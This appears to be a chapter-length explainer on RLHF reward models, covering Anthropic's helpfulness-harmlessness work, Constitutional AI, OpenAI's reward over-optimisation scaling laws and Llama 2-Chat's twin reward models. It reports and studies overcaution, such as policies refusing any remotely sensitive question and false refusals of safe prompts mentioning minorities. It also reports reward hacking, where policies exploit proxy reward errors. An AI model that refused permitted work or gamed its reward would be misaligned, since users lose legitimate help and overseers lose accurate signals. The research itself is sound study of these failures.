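Anthropic trained reward models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For the helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fitted the accuracy *A*, in percent, of a model with *P* parameters and *D* comparisons as

$$A \approx 72 + 1.5\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000} + 0.7\,\log\frac{P}{100\text{ billion}}$$

If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds 1.0 percentage point to accuracy and doubling the parameters adds 0.5. The reward model would have to be about 4.4 times larger to gain as much accuracy as it would from twice the data. The largest of the seven models was 4,000 times the size of the smallest but, by this formula, only 6 points more accurate.

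The formula is a rough guide for this data only. On OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, accuracy changed abruptly between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

### Reward models at least as large as the policy

Anthropic trained policies in the same seven sizes and paired them with reward models in two ways. In one set of runs, every policy was trained against a 52B reward model, which was the same size as the largest policy and 4,000 times the size of the smallest. In the other set, each policy had a reward model of its own size. Policies trained against the smaller reward models eventually scored poorly when evaluated with a 52B reward model. Those scores may have been biased towards policies trained against another 52B reward model, since the two would tend to make the same errors. Neither set included a reward model smaller than its policy, so the results don't contradict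 OpenAI's experience with a 6B reward model and a 175B policy.

Anthropic used the same runs to test how long a policy would keep improving in ways that people would notice. It split its comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It trained the policy against the first reward model and used the second only to score it. Both scores should rise together as long as the policy really improves, but the first should rise above the second if the policy starts to exploit errors peculiar to the first reward model. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first reward model gave higher scores than the second. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

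This test needs no new human labels, but it misses any error that both reward models share. Both were trained on labels from the same crowdworkers, so both could overrate a confident falsehood. Anthropic also limited responses in these runs to 32 tokens, which gave the policy fewer ways to exploit the reward model than it would have in normal use.

### Reward and the square root of KL

Anthropic used a very small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001 compared with 0.02 for InstructGPT. The KL divergence from the initial policy usually stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually below 0.1, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. They still measured the divergence throughout training and found that, for much of each run, the reward rose roughly in proportion to its square root.

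Suppose, for example, that the initial policy writes response A half the time and response B half the time, and that A scores 1 and B scores 0. If training raises the share of A to 55%, the average reward rises by 0.05 and the KL divergence is 0.0050. If the share rises to 60%, the reward rises by 0.10 and the divergence is 0.0201. Doubling the change in the policy therefore doubles the gain in reward but makes the divergence about four times as large. The same holds for any small change, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when the two policies are equal and grows with the square of the distance between them. Nobody had yet optimised the initial policy for the reward, so the reward is not at a minimum or maximum there and changes in direct proportion to the change in the policy.

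If this explanation is right, most of RLHF takes place close to the initial policy. Bai and colleagues suggested that in the straight part of the curve, training might only make the model more likely to choose behaviors it was already capable of. They also suggested that developers could use the line to predict how far a policy must move to earn a given reward, and guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward.

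Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved such a limit. It requires the reference model's scores to have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning roughly that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with spread σ. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \;\le\; \sqrt{2\sigma^2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

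With σ equal to 1, a divergence of 2 allows a gain of at most 2, and a divergence of 8 allows at most 4. A better training algorithm can't beat this limit, because it depends only on the reference model's scores. If those scores are normally distributed, the best policy for the RLHF objective reaches the limit, with a gain of σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²). Mroueh's proof holds at any distance from the reference model, unlike the argument from small changes. However, the limit applies to the reward model's score, and when that score overestimates quality, the true gain is smaller.

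### Refreshing the comparisons

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy improves. Its training data contain few very good responses, and two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. Anthropic therefore collected new comparisons from its newest policies. About once a week for five weeks, it added these to the existing data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and used that to train a new policy. RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, so Anthropic gave the crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

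The final reward model's accuracy was 74% on comparisons from the original model, 70% on those from rejection sampling and 67% on those from the refreshed policies, which is consistent with better responses being harder to rank. To check that the new data helped, Anthropic trained two 52B policies for helpfulness with the same settings and the same number of comparisons. One used 44,000 comparisons from the original model, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. A third of its data came from rejection sampling, so the improvement can't be attributed to the weekly refresh alone.

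The reward model still overestimated how much crowdworkers would prefer the later policies. Much of this error arose because the policies had only added one response to an existing conversation in training, but now took part in whole conversations with the workers.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic found no general alignment tax in its large models, even without mixing pretraining text into reinforcement learning. The 13B and 52B policies improved on most standard tests when the prompt contained no worked examples, and scored about the same as before when it contained some. Small models scored considerably worse after RLHF, although they had never been through SFT on demonstrations. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Havrilla and colleagues that the tax comes mainly from SFT.

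### Too much caution

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict even within the reward model. Anthropic trained a series of reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, changing the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Those trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data tends to score the fuller answer higher, even when a user asks how to rob a bank.

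Mixing the data solved this, and large reward models were less sensitive to the exact proportions. When Anthropic multiplied the weight of the harmlessness loss by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% for the 52B model. This is probably because large models are better at recognising which requests are harmful and can apply different standards to harmful and harmless requests. For a developer who wants one reward model to cover both aims, this is a stronger reason to use a large model than the few points of overall accuracy it gains.

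Even with a 52B reward model, the policy could fail to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to every remotely sensitive question, which greatly limited their usefulness.

To find out why, Anthropic compared the policy's scores with those in the reward model's training data. On red-teaming prompts, the policy's average score was in the upper tail of the scores in the harmlessness data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. On helpfulness prompts, the average was still well within the normal range. The policy had over-optimised harmlessness while it still had room to become more helpful.

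One cause was that harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness. A policy can score well on nearly any red-teaming prompt just by recognising it and writing "I can't answer that", but it has to give a good answer to score well on helpfulness.

The other cause was the instruction to pick the more harmful response. The reward model still learned that the other response was better, but the conversation continued from the worse one, so after the first turn workers were choosing between responses in conversations that had already gone wrong. The data contained many examples of what to avoid and very few of a skilful reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of the plan. Anthropic called an assistant with this skill a "hostage negotiator" and recommended that other developers have workers pick the better response.

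In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited about 4,200 conversations that crowdworkers had marked as the less harmful of a pair, and found few good examples. In only 11.8% did the assistant decline for safety reasons or explain what was wrong with the request. In 44.5% it was harmless because it had failed in some way, such as by misunderstanding the question or producing a string of symbols. The other 43.7% were harmful, and had been preferred only because the alternative was worse. Only one researcher judged each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but good examples were clearly a minority.

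Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three older models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on the data, using SFT and then DPO. The models refused almost nothing when trained on the helpfulness half alone. When trained on all the data, they refused 44% to 63% of unsafe prompts, but also 16% to 34% of safe ones. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the figures include some confused replies.

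False refusals were also uneven across groups. One model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 30% of those that mentioned young people. Terms for some minorities appear more often in the red-teaming prompts, and the model had apparently learned to treat the terms themselves as a sign of harm. Removing every conversation with such a term from the data cut that model's refusals of safe prompts on a standard test from 34% to 23%, but made little difference to another model.

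Chehbouni and colleagues argue that later papers have been too quick to accept false refusals as an unavoidable result of making models safe, when poor data causes many of them. The evidence supports this. But when a request really is harmful, better data wouldn't remove the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, because the more helpful answer is often the more dangerous one.

Anthropic's immediate fix was to use a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, without changing the reward model or its data. The final policies engaged more readily but still avoided some questions, and one measure of harmlessness stopped improving during training, probably because of the new mix of prompts. In 2023, Meta instead used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2-Chat.

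### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. People supplied a short list of written principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples. Crowdworkers still provided the helpfulness labels.

The first stage is SFT on responses that a model has revised itself. Anthropic gave red-teaming prompts to a model trained by RLHF only to be helpful, and the model usually answered them. Anthropic then asked the model to criticise its response according to a principle and to rewrite the response accordingly. It did this four times for each prompt, each time choosing one of 16 principles at random.

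One published example uses a question about stealing from a grocery store, which InstructGPT had answered with practical suggestions. The helpful model's first response recommended going when the shop was busy and taking small items. The critique pointed out that this was advice on committing a crime. The revision advised against stealing and suggested food banks and assistance programmes for anyone who couldn't afford groceries. Many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well.

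Anthropic used 182,831 red-teaming prompts. People had written 42,496 of them, and a model had written the rest. Four revisions per prompt gave about 731,000 responses. To preserve helpfulness, Anthropic added about 271,000 ordinary responses from the helpful model, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the whole set. The fine-tuned model was less harmful than the helpful model, but also less helpful. It was more harmful than an assistant trained by RLHF on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its main purpose was to give reinforcement learning a better starting point.

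In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each red-teaming prompt. Another language model was given both responses and a randomly chosen principle, and answered a multiple-choice question about which response was better. Its probability for each answer became the label, so a label could be 70% for one response and 30% for the other. Anthropic trained a reward model on a mix of these 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as before.

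In one variant, the labelling model reasoned step by step before it answered. Because it had already written out an argument for one side, its labels were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. Anthropic therefore limited the labels to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model must put the two scores 4.6 apart to match a label of 99%, but only 0.41 apart to match one of 60%. The limit therefore reduces the extra reward that a policy can earn by being even more cautious.

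Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant to be much less harmful than the one trained on human harmlessness labels, and nearly as helpful. The variant with reasoning was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. Bai and colleagues found that the new assistant was almost never evasive. When asked about the best career path for a woman, Anthropic's earlier assistant had apologised and declined to respond, while the new one recommended any career that she was passionate about and that used her talents.

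This comparison doesn't show that AI labels are better than human ones. Anthropic had told the crowdworkers in the new test to prefer engagement to evasion when two responses were equally harmless. The workers who labelled the older data had no such instruction, so the reward model trained on their choices probably rewarded evasion. Human labels collected under the new instruction might have done just as well. Reinforcement learning with AI labels also started from the model fine-tuned on revisions, whereas the RLHF baselines started from a plain pretrained model, because Anthropic had by then found that context distillation added little.

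In this experiment, the kind of response that the harmlessness data rewarded seems to have mattered more than the amount of that data. Harmlessness comparisons made up 57% of the new reward model's data, about twice their share in HH-RLHF, yet evasiveness nearly disappeared. The baselines used the same prompts in reinforcement learning, so the choice of prompts can't explain the difference.

Over-optimisation recurred in a new form. When Anthropic trained the assistant for too long, it became harsh towards users who asked harmful questions, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to red-teaming prompts. Anthropic rewrote some of the principles to discourage preachy or accusatory responses, which seemed to help. Making the same correction with human labels would have required giving the crowdworkers new instructions and collecting another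 round of comparisons.

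## The 2022 over-optimisation experiments: reward model size measured against a known reward

OpenAI used a reward model of 6 billion parameters for InstructGPT, and Anthropic used one of 52 billion for its largest assistant. Neither company could say exactly how much quality a policy lost by exploiting the reward model's errors. Measuring that loss would have required human ratings at many points in many training runs, with enough ratings to detect small differences. In October 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided the need for these ratings by using a model in place of people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they treated the scores of one large "gold" reward model as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its judgements, optimised policies against the proxies, and used the gold model to check whether the policies had improved.

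### Gold and proxy models

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A policy generated pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts, and the response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, 90,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In most experiments the policy had 1.2 billion parameters, so the proxies ranged from 0.0025 to 2.5 times its size. Gao and colleagues also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, but left them out because they did little better than chance.

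They optimised against each proxy using PPO, normally without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, which generates *n* responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without further training. To make scores comparable, they set the initial policy's average score to zero and the standard deviation of the gold scores to one.

In one example, a 12-million-parameter proxy chose the answer to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, it picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 responses, it picked a description of a tornado as a swirling cloud of air. The proxy score rose to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

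### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by *d*, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. Anthropic had already found that reward rises roughly in proportion to this distance for much of a run. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated the divergence from *n*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 1.4 for 10 responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Strictly speaking, it is an upper bound, as Mroueh lists it, because a policy that always writes the same response has a divergence of zero whatever *n* is. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gave a bound that also accounts for how likely the chosen response was initially.

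With *R* for the average gold score, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α and β are constants fitted to the results separately for each method. This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty, which has the same symbol but was zero in these runs.

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at *d* = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is its position.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log *d* − β. Setting this to zero gives

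$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Because of the exponential, a small change in β can move the peak a long way. The table shows two illustrative cases for reinforcement learning, both with α = 1.

| β | *d* at the peak | KL at the peak | Gold score at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
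| 1/3 | 7.4 | 55 | 2.46 | 403 |

Reducing β by a sixth lets the policy move 2.7 times as far in KL before its score starts to fall, and raises the best score by 37%. The curve is fairly flat near the peak, so overshooting by a moderate amount loses only part of the gain. For example, a policy on the first curve that continues to a KL of 55 still scores 1.48.

The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log *d* with log(1 + *d*) fixes that, but the resulting curve was substantially worse at predicting later scores from earlier ones.

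Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it, so a KL of 10 represents a different amount of optimisation for each method. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than against KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

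### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the proxy would not produce a peak in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise that happens to be high. If the two have equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls.

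The gold score can fall only if the proxy's errors change as the policy moves away from the training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data, and a proxy that learns this rule will keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Gao and colleagues thought that such errors were mostly responsible for the β term and that ordinary noise lowered α.

### Reward model size

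Larger proxy reward models were more robust to over-optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, α and β both changed smoothly with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, while β fell as the proxy grew.

If α is the same for every size, a larger reward model gives little advantage early in training. In the example above, the two curves differ by 6% at *d* = 2 and by 67% at *d* = 7.4. A short run could therefore make a small reward model look as good as a large one. This may be one reason the 6B and 175B reward models seemed equally good in OpenAI's preliminary experiments for InstructGPT.

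β fell roughly logarithmically with reward model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters lowered it by about the same amount. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because β would reach zero at some finite size and over-optimisation would disappear. The fitted trend is therefore unreliable for reward models much larger than the 3B ones in the experiment.

### Quantity of data

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, all sizes improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need substantially fewer comparisons to pass the threshold. The 2022 version of the paper warns that this last finding contradicted other results inside OpenAI and might be peculiar to the setup.

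Adding new comparisons lowered the reward model's loss much more than repeating the same ones. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss on held-out data down to 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684 and didn't improve the gold score at all. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought the loss to 0.655.

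Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed a formula for how the height of the peak depends on it. They used a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score a policy could reach grew in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log *M*) from 2.5 to 3.6, and doubling the data again would add only 0.1. Plain log *M* fitted nearly as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n sampling and a mathematical approximation of reinforcement learning, but did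 not train any policies.

Size and data might both matter only because they make the reward model more accurate. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever their size and quantity of data. But small differences in loss don't reliably show which model is more robust. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seed. Optimising against the one with the highest loss did not lead to over-optimisation, while optimising against others with lower losses did.

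### The KL penalty and early stopping

In separate runs with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. Policies that had moved the same distance *d* had the same gold score with or without the penalty, although the proxy score was higher with it. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, which has the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They cautioned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

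Stopping early can still be valuable. Without a gold model, a developer can't see where the true reward peaks, and a KL penalty at least keeps the policy from going far past that point. But the right strength for the penalty is hard to find. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, a coefficient of 0.2 prevented over-optimisation but significantly reduced performance. When they combined five reward models so that the policy gained little from responses on which the models disagreed, a coefficient of 0.01 prevented over-optimisation with no notable loss of performance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related argument that a KL penalty limits the damage a faulty proxy can do but doesn't repair the proxy. According to Lambert, the penalty is still the most popular safeguard of its kind in RLHF.

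Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons, as Anthropic did each week, does repair the proxy. The formula for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and α and β stay the same, its final score is

$$k\,R_{\text{RL}}(d/k) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k)$$

Using *k* rounds instead of one adds β*d* log *k* to the reward. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and *d* = 4.5, a single round gives a reward of 1.79. The second round adds 1.25, the third 0.73 and the fourth 0.52.

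Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds with a 7B gold model. As the formula predicts, the gains diminished, in most cases after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all earlier rounds as well as the latest mattered a great deal.

### Larger policies did not over-optimise sooner

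Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy is better at finding the reward model's errors by optimising policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

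Making the policy five times larger did not bring the peak forward as much as making the reward model five times smaller, although both change the size ratio by the same factor. This suggests that the reward model's own size matters more than its size relative to the policy, which would help explain why a 6B reward model could work for a 175B policy.

Gao and colleagues offered a possible explanation. The ideal policy for the RLHF objective is the initial policy with the probability of each response reweighted according to its reward. A larger model starts with a better set of responses, but the reweighting is the same.

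Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and a 6B policy is far less capable than the models that developers train today. Wolf and colleagues nonetheless cited the result to help justify using a policy of only 410 million parameters.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions. A weak model, GPT-4o-mini, checked each response against a list of criteria and supplied the reward. At regular intervals, three much stronger models reviewed the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited a policy with meeting. At all three sizes, the stronger models unanimously rejected about 39% of these new credits at first, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points.

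### From the gold model to people

The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and sometimes a poor one. From 30,000 answers to the riddle about holes and water, the proxy picked one that described a pothole as a structural vulnerability. The gold model scored it at 0.55, above the correct answer, "A sponge", so the change counted as an improvement. The experiment can't detect a policy that exploits the gold model's errors.

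This affects the finding on size in particular. A proxy identical to the gold model would show no over-optimisation, however inaccurate the gold model's scores were. As proxies approach the gold model's size, they may look more robust partly because they share its mistakes. The version of the paper published in 2023 adds a warning that the method gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and probably underestimates it more as the proxy nears the gold model in size. The largest proxy was half the size of the gold model, so the benefit of size is more certain among the smaller proxies.

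The labels were also cleaner than human ones, because the gold model's preferences were always consistent, while OpenAI's labellers often disagreed with one another. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which used language models to simulate human labellers, the measured quality of best-of-n responses kept rising with *n* when the labels were clean. Among the shares of labels the researchers tried flipping, only those of 25% or more made quality eventually fall as *n* increased. Coste and colleagues also found over-optimisation hard to observe in best-of-n sampling until they flipped 25% of their labels. Gao and colleagues did observe it with clean labels, so noise isn't necessary, but it probably makes the problem start sooner.

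Both simplifications make over-optimisation look milder than it would be with people, so a developer can't reliably take a safe KL from these curves, even for models of the same size. The direction of the size effect is better supported. Coste and colleagues saw a similar trend with openly available models, using a 7B gold model, a 1.4B policy and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, this time with a quarter of the labels wrong.

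## Llama 2-Chat: separate reward models for helpfulness and safety

In 2023, Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, from its Llama 2 base models. It published the weights of all but the 34B model. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, whereas Anthropic had trained a single one on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Meta used a rule to decide which of its two reward models would score a response. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the whole pipeline, from SFT through several rounds of rejection sampling to PPO.

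### 27,540 examples in place of millions

Meta started SFT with public instruction data, but found that many third-party datasets lacked variety and quality, especially for dialogue. It set aside millions of these examples and paid annotators to write new prompts and responses. Touvron and colleagues report that results "notably improved", though they give no figures. Meta stopped collecting examples at 27,540, about twice as many as OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, and trained on them for two epochs.

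Data from different vendors produced markedly different models, so paying for data did not guarantee its quality. To check the data, the team compared 180 human-written responses with the SFT model's and was surprised to find that the model's were often just as good. Because more demonstrations would have taught the model little, Meta moved its annotation budget to comparisons between responses. It made the same change for safety after only a few thousand demonstrations, because the model's safe responses were already more detailed than the average annotator's.

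### Over a million comparisons in 14 batches

Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses and chose the better one, rating it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. The two responses came from different versions of the model, sampled with different degrees of randomness. OpenAI's labellers had ranked up to nine responses to each prompt, but Meta used pairs because it wanted as many different prompts as possible.

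The comparisons arrived in weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the fourteenth had 249,356. All the batches together had 1,418,091, about 8.5 times as many as Anthropic's HH-RLHF. In Interconnects' *Llama 2*, Nathan Lambert's estimates of their cost at market rates range from about $8 million to $25 million.

Like Anthropic, Meta gathered new comparisons from its latest models before each round of tuning, to keep the reward model accurate on their responses. As the models improved, annotators rated more pairs as nearly equal. Meta also asked them to write harder prompts over time.

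Meta also added public preference data. Answering questions on Hugging Face's page for *Llama 2*, the team said most of the gains came from the data it had collected itself, probably because that data matched the model's own outputs.

For safety comparisons, annotators tried to provoke an unsafe response and then picked the safer of the two responses, whereas Anthropic's annotators picked the more harmful one. Under Meta's guidelines, a good reply to a dangerous request would deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, and add further information if possible. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of the pairs, both were safe in 47%, and only the preferred response was safe in 18%. Meta left out any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

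### Two reward models

Meta initialised both reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. If a reward model lacks a fact the policy has learned, such as the date a treaty was signed, it can't distinguish the right date from an invented one, and the policy can get just as much reward for inventing dates.

This is an argument against reward models much smaller than the policy, because a small chat model has learned fewer facts than a large one. Meta trained reward models in several sizes, including 70B. With the same amount of data, larger ones were generally more accurate, and accuracy was still rising when data collection ended. Meta didn't report which size scored the policies, as Lambert pointed out at the time. It reported using the best reward model available at each round, so 70B is a reasonable guess. The reward model would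 then be the same size as the 70B policy and, if the same reward models scored every policy, ten times the size of the 7B one.

A second reward model adds little to the memory that PPO needs. Suppose that the policy, reference model, value function and both reward models had 70 billion parameters each. By the arithmetic used above for InstructGPT, they would take up

$$16 \times (70 + 70) + 2 \times (70 + 70 + 70) = 2{,}660 \text{ GB}$$

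and the second reward model would account for 140 GB of that, or about 5%.

Meta trained both reward models on a mix of helpfulness and safety data. The helpfulness model used all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons plus a sample of safety and public data. The safety model used 90% safety data, from Meta and Anthropic, and 10% helpfulness data. That 10% especially improved its accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe.

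Meta also used the annotators' ratings in the loss, by adding a margin *m* that grows with the strength of the preference:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The Llama 2 paper tested a small set of margins (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for the four ratings, from the weakest preference to the strongest) and a large set (0, 1, 2 and 3). Suppose the reward model scores a significantly better response 1 point above the other. The loss is 0.31 without a margin, 0.69 with a margin of 1 and 2.13 with a margin of 3, so training with the larger margin pushes the two scores much further apart.

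| Accuracy of the helpfulness model (%) | Significantly better | Negligibly better | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins | 80.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margins | 80.7 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The gain was small. Margins also pushed scores towards the two extremes, and PPO can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards.

The safety reward model had an additional loss term that trained it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Overall accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe responses that scored below 0.5 rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. A rule that applies a threshold to the safety score needs this term, because training on comparisons alone doesn't give a single score a fixed meaning.

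Each final reward model was the more accurate of the two on its own kind of data.

| Accuracy (%) | Helpfulness comparisons | Safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model | 63.2 | 62.8 |
| Safety reward model | 56.2 | 64.5 |
| GPT-4, asked to choose | 58.6 | 58.1 |

These averages are low because so many pairs were close. When one response was significantly better, the safety model was right 94.3% of the time on safety comparisons, and the helpfulness model 80.7% of the time on helpfulness comparisons.

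Touvron and colleagues argue that a single reward model would have a harder task, because it would have to identify adversarial prompts as well as choose the better response. Their results support this only in part. The helpfulness model, which had trained on some safety data, scored less than two points below the safety model on safety. They also don't report results for a single reward model trained on all the data, which would have tested the claim directly.

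The two reward models disagreed sharply on some responses. An explanation of how people set up Ponzi schemes scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help a dealer sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. With two scores, the developer can choose which one to use for a given prompt.

### Rejection sampling, then PPO

After SFT, Meta trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4 it used only rejection sampling. The latest 70B model generated several responses to each prompt, and the best available reward model scored them. Meta then fine-tuned on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, in much the same way as in SFT. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 responses scores on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 scores 2.5 above it.

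Rejection sampling generates many responses to each prompt, all from the policy at the start of the round. PPO generates only one response per prompt but updates the policy after each batch, so later responses come from an improved policy. Meta ran PPO last, starting from a rejection sampling checkpoint. According to Interconnects, PPO slightly improved results in some evaluations.

RLHF made the model's responses less varied, particularly to factual questions. To get the best results from 10 to 100 samples, Meta had to raise the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to between 1.2 and 1.3. The model also got worse at some tasks. V3, which Meta trained only on responses from V2, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by including the best responses from all earlier rounds in later training.

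Meta used rejection sampling only with the 70B model. It fine-tuned the smaller models on the 70B responses that the reward model had selected, then trained them further with PPO. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 33% for the 7B base model to 57% for the 7B chat model, compared with a rise from 50% to 64% at 70B. The 7B model's gain reflects the whole process, and Meta did not measure how much of it came from the 70B model's responses.

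PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each, for a total of roughly 100,000 to 200,000 responses. At about 330 seconds per iteration, this took 18 to 37 hours for the 70B model. Meta set the KL coefficient β to 0.01 for the 7B and 13B models and 0.005 for the 34B and 70B models, without explaining the difference. It also whitened the rewards, which normally means rescaling them to have a standard deviation of 1. At a KL divergence of 20, the penalty would then lower the reward by 0.2 standard deviations for the two smaller models and 0.1 for the two larger ones. This penalty is light, but Meta also used held-out prompts to decide when to stop training early.

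To check for over-optimisation, Meta also scored the policies with a reward model trained on public preference data, and the scores did not diverge from those of its own reward models. Meta's reward models still seem to have overrated Llama 2-Chat. From V3 onwards, they scored it above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety, but in a human evaluation on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the final 70B model was about equal to ChatGPT, winning 36% of comparisons and tying 31.5%.

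### The threshold rule

During PPO, each response gets a safety score *R_s* and a helpfulness score *R_h*, both between 0 and 1. Meta had tagged the prompts that might lead to unsafe responses. The combined score is

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The trainer converts *R_c* to log-odds, log(*R_c*/(1 − *R_c*)), which undoes the logistic function that mapped the score to a value between 0 and 1. It then whitens the result and subtracts the KL penalty.

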